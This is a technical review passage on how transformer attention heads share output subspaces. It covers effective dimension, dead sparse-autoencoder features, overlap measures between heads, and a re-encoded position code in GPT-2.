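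To find where real attention layers lose effective dimension, Wang and colleagues stacked the averaged values of all heads into one vector and treated the heads' output matrices as one matrix. The variation of the layer's output in any direction is then the product of how much the stacked values vary in the corresponding direction and how strongly the output matrix passes that variation on. In the strongest output directions, the variation followed that of the stacked values, while in the weakest directions its decline came mainly from the output matrix.

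The February 2026 preprint offers overlap between heads as an intuitive explanation for this, while the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, also titled *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, states it as the cause. Overlap would have the observed effect, but so would heads that each write strongly in some of their own directions and weakly in others. The preprint's decomposition doesn't distinguish between these two explanations. It does make it unlikely that the effect comes from heads sharing keys and values, since the effect appears in models with and without such sharing.

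Chance alone would also produce some of the overlap. If the stacked values varied equally in every direction and each head wrote to a randomly oriented subspace, then by random-matrix theory the attention output would have an effective dimension of about 80 per cent of the width. An MLP layer with random output directions, and four times as many equally active, independent neurons as the stream has dimensions, would reach about 97 per cent. These figures are calculated, not measured, but they suggest that the number of output directions alone could account for about half of the 30-point gap between attention and MLP outputs. Training would have to explain the rest of the gap, and the fall from 80 to about 60 per cent.

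The distinction between exact and effective dimension also matters for separating the heads' contributions after they are summed. Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, argues that individual contributions cannot be recovered from the sum. For BERT base, which has 12 heads of width 64, the paper puts the ambiguity at 12 × 64 − 64 = 704 numbers per token in each layer. That count is right if all the heads write to the same 64 dimensions. If they write to independent subspaces, the sum has 768 dimensions, as many as the heads' outputs combined, so anyone who knows the output matrix can invert it and recover every head's contribution exactly.

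This inversion becomes fragile when the effective dimension is low. In Llama-3.1-8B, a quarter of the attention output's singular values are below 1 per cent of the largest. Where the output matrix causes these weak directions, inverting it greatly magnifies any error in them. Inverting is harder at a later layer in any case, because that layer receives only the running total in the residual stream.

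Cirrincione's results on exact rank agree with the recursion for the subspace bound. Cirrincione proves that adding the attention output raises the rank of almost every set of input states that does not already have the largest possible rank. The abstract also claims that no stack of attention layers can produce directions outside the span of the token embeddings. This contradicts the theorem, since the rank can only rise if the states gain new directions. The OV matrices in the 2,048-wide model of Muşat and colleagues do add new directions.

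### Dead features in sparse autoencoders

A low effective dimension causes practical problems for sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break activations into interpretable parts. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Many features are dead, which Wang and colleagues define as never activating over ten million tokens.

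Autoencoders with 32,768 features, 64 of them active at a time, were trained on three layers of Llama-3.1-8B. For attention outputs, 76, 55 and 57 per cent of the features were dead, compared with 0.1, 8 and 0.1 per cent for the residual stream after the same layers. Training usually starts from random feature directions. A random direction lies mostly outside the space spanned by the strongest directions of the attention output, so many features never match an activation well enough to be used.

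Wang and colleagues therefore initialised the features within the span of the 768 strongest directions. In the middle layer, with 50 features active at a time, this cut the number of dead features from about 16,100 to 4 and lowered the reconstruction error by 5 per cent. With a million features and an optimiser suited to sparse updates, the share of dead features fell from 87 per cent to below 1 per cent.

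This success supports their explanation, but effective dimension can't be the only cause of dead features. With 65,536 features and 32 active, 61 per cent of the features were dead for the residual stream after the middle layer, compared with 1.4 per cent eight layers later. The effective dimension was almost the same at both places, at 88 and 89 per cent of the width. Wang and colleagues do not establish the causal mechanism.

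### Comparing heads in pairs

The effective dimension describes all the heads of a layer together. To compare two heads, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* uses the principal angles between their subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on until no dimensions remain. The Projection Kernel is

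Σ_i cos² θ_i

For two heads of width 64, the overlap ranges from 0 when their output subspaces are perpendicular to 64 when they are identical. If the subspaces share ten dimensions and are otherwise perpendicular, the overlap is 10.

This measure compares exact subspaces, so every direction a head can write in counts equally, however much the head uses it. The composition ratio, by contrast, gives more weight to strongly amplified directions. In GPT-2 small, the two measures broadly agree across all pairs of heads, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3 per cent of either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19, so the two measures identify different pairs as the strongest.

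To decide which measure is more informative, the study used the known circuit in GPT-2 small for completing sentences such as "John gave a drink to". It ranked pairs of heads by how much the earlier head's output overlaps with what the later head reads, then checked whether the top pairs contained heads with a known role. It scored each ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking would score roughly 0.25, because 36 of the model's 144 heads had a known role.

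| What the later head reads with | Projection Kernel | Composition ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| Keys | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| Values | 0.289 | 0.215 |

By this test, the composition ratio is hardly better than chance except for keys. The kernel does much better for queries and keys but only slightly better than chance for values. A third measure, which compares matrices after rotating them to match, scored 0.428 for values. On average, the kernel also beat the ratio in two other models with about half a billion parameters each. But a measure scores well on this test by finding heads that matter in one circuit, and its score drops if it also finds strong connections used elsewhere.

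Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream have an average kernel of 64²/768, or 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The study found that the kernels between the output subspaces of GPT-2's heads depart clearly from this distribution. Pairs of heads with the same role in the circuit also tend to have more similar subspaces than other pairs.

A layer can be crowded even though no two of its heads share much. In a layer of twelve heads, if each pair has a kernel of 5.3 out of 64, each head's overlaps with the other eleven add up to about 59. Pairwise overlaps near the chance level are therefore compatible with the low effective dimension of the whole layer.

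*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* found roughly this situation in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It compared the second-layer heads that contribute to attending to the previous token. Its similarity measure weights each direction by how much the data vary along it, so unlike the kernel, it ignores directions the model never uses. The baseline was the similarity of random matrices weighted the same way.

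For previous-token heads, both the subspaces they read from and the subspaces they write to were about as similar as random ones, with the read subspaces perhaps slightly less similar and the write subspaces slightly more. The researchers call these effects very weak. The results were much the same for heads that attend to the last punctuation mark or line break, though the extra similarity between the subspaces they write to was a little clearer. If the pattern is real, it suggests that several heads attend to the same token, read different information from it and write the results to partly shared subspaces.

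### Finding subspaces without knowing the heads

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) studied the stream itself rather than the heads. They looked for a way to divide it into perpendicular subspaces that each contain one kind of information. Their method relies on many features being mutually exclusive. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "a".

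They first showed why this matters with a small artificial network that had to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, and at most one feature from each group was active at a time. After training, features from different groups had perpendicular directions, while features from the same group overlapped. Overlap within a group does little harm because the network never has to read two features from the same group at once.

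To find the subspaces in a real model, Huang and Hahn rotate the stream, split its coordinates into groups and examine the part of each activation in each group. If a group contains one kind of information, these parts gather around a limited set of directions, so each has a close neighbour from some other text. Neighbours are further away when a group mixes two kinds, because every combination of the two produces a different point. They adjust the rotation to make neighbours as close as possible, and merge groups that still carry much information about each other.

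They tested the result on five pieces of information that known circuits in GPT-2 small use, such as the previous token or the position of a sentence's subject. For each one, they replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from a different text and measured the effect on the output. They used a Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect was, on a scale from 0, when all subspaces contribute equally, to near 1, when one subspace accounts for nearly the whole effect. The average coefficient was 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random division of the stream and 0.56 for subspaces built from the features of a sparse autoencoder.

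The previous token gave the clearest result, with a coefficient of 0.89 compared with 0.36 for a random division. For the subject's name, the coefficient was only 0.50, below the 0.6 that Huang and Hahn consider satisfactory. In the stream after the fifth layer, they found separate subspaces for the current token, the previous token, the position and the topic of the text, and each kept the same meaning across many inputs.

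The subspaces for the current and previous token look like the labelled copies t_cat and V1 t_ice of the attention-only argument. But the comparison is limited, because Huang and Hahn's method always divides the stream into perpendicular parts and so can't show that the subspaces are perpendicular. The method also sorts directions by what they represent, whereas a path subspace belongs to particular heads. If several heads fetch the previous token and write it to the same place, the copies belong to several paths in the attention-only argument, but the method finds one subspace.

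They also applied the method to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, using texts that contradict facts the models learned in training, such as one in which Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, replacing the contents of one 256-dimensional subspace could stop the model from answering "Physics" from memory, while a 64-dimensional subspace mattered only for answering "Literature" from the text. No detailed circuits for these models are available to check the result against.

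### A second position code in GPT-2

Position information offers a more direct test for labelled copies, because GPT-2 adds a known vector for each position to the stream. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) found five heads in GPT-2 small that write the position into the stream again, four in the second layer and one in the third. After they subtracted from each head's output its average for the same current token, position accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of the remaining variation.

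The heads' new position code uses mostly different directions from the original position embeddings. Ten directions contain 99.8 per cent of the variation in the original embeddings, but only 0.2 to 19 per cent of the variation in what the five heads write about position. With random directions, the figure would be about 1.3 per cent. The new vectors are about as long as the original ones or longer, so the heads do more than slightly adjust the existing code.

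Three of the heads convey position through their attention weights, unlike the simplest labelled copy, in which a head attends to position 5 and writes V p_5. These heads attend mostly to the marker at the start of the text. The state there is the same whatever the current position, so copying it can't convey that position. The attention weight can, because it changes smoothly as the text goes on. A function of the position embedding predicts this weight with an R² of 0.91 to nearly 1.00. The paper's main text describes the heads as moving the position of the token they attend to, but its appendix shows that these three generate a code for the current position.

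A coefficient indicates the position here, as in the rotary models that Ruscio and colleagues studied. Someone who interprets the direction by its label would conclude only that the head had fetched the start marker.

The heads share some of the new directions. Adler and colleagues measured the overlap between heads as the average cos² of the principal angles, which would be about 0.004 for random subspaces. The overlap was 0.61 for the two heads that attend to ordinary tokens, but only 0.02 for two of the others. No pair was perpendicular. This fits poorly with the paper's earlier statement that each head writes to its own subspace. That statement is based on the directions that best decode the position, rather than the directions the heads write in.

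To test whether later layers use the new code, Adler and colleagues identified the 20 dimensions that best capture it and removed them from the outputs of the five heads. They left the original position embeddings in the stream.

| What they removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| The 20 dimensions, from the five heads | 0.0117 |
| The same dimensions, from second-layer heads that do not write the code | 0.0003 |
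| 20 random dimensions | 0.0011 |

The increase is 38 times as large as with the other heads and about 11 times as large as with random dimensions. The paper mostly quotes the larger ratio. Neither control removes as much of the heads' output, since 20 random dimensions would contain only about 3 per cent of it on average. The comparison therefore shows that later layers use what the five heads write in these dimensions, but not that this output matters more than other outputs of the same size.

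The effect was small in absolute terms, lowering the probability of the correct token by about 1.2 per cent on average. It was more than twice as large for tokens inside numbers and almost absent for punctuation. The attention patterns of third-layer heads changed most, which suggests that these heads use the code more than others do.

Adler and colleagues suggest that the new code is useful because it is separate from token information and each head can adjust its strength, but they present this as an interpretation. They found no such group of heads in Gemma-2-2B, which uses rotary positions and so has no position embeddings to re-encode.

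### Separate information in shared heads

Heads can write to overlapping subspaces without mixing up information. Suppose two heads write to the same plane, and the model uses the plane's horizontal direction for one fact and its vertical direction for another. Their subspaces overlap completely, but a later layer can still read each fact separately as long as the two heads' contributions add up to the correct value in each direction.

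*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) studies this situation in transformers trained on artificial sequences. Several independent hidden factors generate each sequence, and the model must track all of them to predict what comes next. The trained models represented the factors in perpendicular subspaces of the residual stream, but the heads did not always follow this division. Some specialised in one factor, some worked together on one, and some contributed to several. The arrangement depended on the statistical properties of the sequences, the number of heads and the course of training.

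The task determines only the total that all heads write in each subspace. If the correct update requires a coefficient of 1 in some direction, one head can supply all of it, or two heads can supply 0.3 and 0.7. The study therefore proposes a measure that combines the attention weights of all heads with what their OV matrices write in a given subspace. This measure can follow a simple rule even when no single head's attention pattern makes sense.

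The path expansion can therefore separate contributions by head that the model's computation doesn't distinguish. If V1 t_cat and V2 t_cat point the same way, that direction doesn't identify which head moved the information about "cat", but the model's computation may not depend on the difference. However, the sequences in this study were designed to have independent factors, and natural language may not separate into factors as cleanly.

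### Heads that may erase information

Sharing a subspace is also a requirement for erasing, which Elhage and colleagues suspect of some heads whose OV matrices have large negative eigenvalues.

Measures of overlap ignore signs, so they can't distinguish a head that doubles a component from one that cancels it. The Projection Kernel, for example, uses squared cosines and can give both heads the same score. This matters for a head that the kernel study found in GPT-2 small. L4H7, the eighth head of the fifth layer, attends almost entirely to its own position. It reads from directions that many earlier heads write to, and writes to directions that many later heads read from.

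*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* suggests that L4H7 relays information to later layers, but notes that the residual stream would carry that information forward anyway. A head that attends only to its own position would have a more obvious use in partly erasing or rescaling what earlier heads wrote. Checking the signs of its OV matrix's eigenvalues and comparing its output with the part of the stream it reads would help distinguish these possibilities.
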